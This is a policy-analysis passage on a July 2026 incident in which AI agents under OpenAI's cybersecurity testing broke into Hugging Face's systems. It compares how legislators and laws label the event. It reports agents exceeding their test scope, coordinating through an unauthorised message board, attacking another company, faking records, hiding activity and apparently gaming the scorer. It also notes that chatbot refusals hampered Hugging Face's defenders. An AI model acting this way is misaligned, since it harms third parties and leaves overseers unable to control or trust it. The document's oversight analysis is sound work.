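These definitions applied to a real case in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, and less to steal answers.

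Given that finding, "reward hacking" is the best research term for the agents' apparent motive, though it would fully apply only to the agents that raised their scores. CAISI would call fooling the scorer "grader gaming" and stealing the answers "solution contamination". "Cyberattack" describes what the agents did to Hugging Face, and "loss of control" describes what happened to OpenAI's supervision of them. These labels can all be accurate at once, but they imply different fixes.

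The legal definitions would also treat the case differently. Article 15 of the AI Act would protect a high-risk system from unauthorised outsiders, but here the AI agents were the attackers. California's loss-of-control clause would apply only if someone was injured, and the published accounts mention no injuries. Its deception clause fits better, since about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained records that agents had successfully faked. The exception for tests of deception probably would not apply, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skills. The state would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

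The Hawley-Blumenthal definition easily covers the incident, since the agents went outside the intended scope of their test and tried to hide what they were doing. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Senator Blumenthal's office, refers to "loss-of-control scenarios like those seen in the Hugging Face breach". That description is correct under the bill, but the definition is broad enough that it would also apply if one agent had only opened a forbidden web page.

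The answer is less clear under the European Code's definition. Casar (2026) wrote in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations had continued. If so, people could have shut the agents down earlier and did not. OpenAI could no longer direct the agents reliably, but it may still have been able to stop them.

Members of Congress started to write to OpenAI ten days after it acknowledged its agents' role.

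| Who | Main labels | Remedy or request |
|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, July | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | A briefing and more secure test environments |
| Cantwell, July | "Complex cyberattack" | Federal testing of advanced models |
| Casar and 28 colleagues, August | "Cybersecurity incident"; cheating the evaluation | Release of the logs, hearings and federal guardrails |
| Schiff and colleagues, August | "Breach" | Reliable access to American models |
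| Blumenthal, September | "Rogue operation"; cheating on tests | Mandatory independent auditing |
| Hawley, September | "Rogue"; "subversion of human oversight" | A Senate investigation |
| Van Hollen, September | A hacking attack | Access to information for federal cybersecurity agencies |
| Sanders, September | Technology "escaping their control" | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development |

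The term "reward hacking" does not appear in Casar's letters, Blumenthal's letter, or the letter from Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. Some members described the idea in plainer words. Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the agents had looked for "opportunities to cheat on performance tests", and his footnote links to the part of METR's report about the scorer. But most of his letter is about concealment and outside audits. He also wrote that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime".

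Greg Casar and 28 other House members asked the most precise questions, in a letter released by the Office of Representative Casar (2026) on 10 August. They asked what the agents' objective was, why the agents had acquired it, and whether OpenAI had seen agents "cheat, game, or defeat" other evaluations. They also requested the task prompt and the "scoring incentives". An engineer would need the same information to investigate reward hacking, but by 2026 members could ask about a machine gaming its score without knowing the technical term. Two of the signatories, Bill Foster and Paul Tonko, had questioned witnesses at the 2018 hearing, where OpenAI's boat race entered the record only in written answers.

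Members' labels for the breach tend to match the remedies they proposed. Ogles and Ramirez called it a cyber incident and wanted safer test environments, while Sanders spoke of technology escaping control and, as the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. But each member's committee could explain both the label and the remedy. Ogles chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Hawley, who opened the investigation, chairs one on disaster management. At a hearing on AI and telecommunications reported by the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell proposed testing by the National Laboratories and other federal experts. Casar is an exception to the pattern. He used the milder label "cybersecurity incident" in August but agreed in September to sponsor the House version of Sanders's ban.

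Hawley and Blumenthal also sponsored the same bill but emphasized different aspects of the same events. Hawley cited researchers who feared human extinction and called OpenAI's decision to continue the tests "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blumenthal stressed the limits on outside investigators and presented the bill as a way to make independent auditing mandatory. The bill requires companies to take part in government testing, but the department has to arrange independent assessments only "to the extent feasible". The bill's ban on deployment would not have stopped the test. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it did not intend to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

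A remedy chosen for one label can make another problem worse. If the danger is misuse by people, developers can train models to refuse more requests. That is a natural response to the covert tests reported in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), in which the Government Accountability Office got four chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. But in the letter from Schiff's office, the senators complained that such refusals had already hampered Hugging Face's defence, because its staff had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack. More refusals of that kind would have hindered the staff further without changing the agents' reason to study the scorer.

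Better isolation would make it harder for agents to harm another company, but they could still try to fool a scorer inside their own test environment. To deal with that, developers would have to change how they score and train the agents, and auditors would have to compare the scores with the work done. Casar's letter of 2 September listed the task prompt and scoring incentives among the items that OpenAI had still not provided. He noted that the two published reports described them but did not reproduce them, so outsiders could not check what the test had rewarded.
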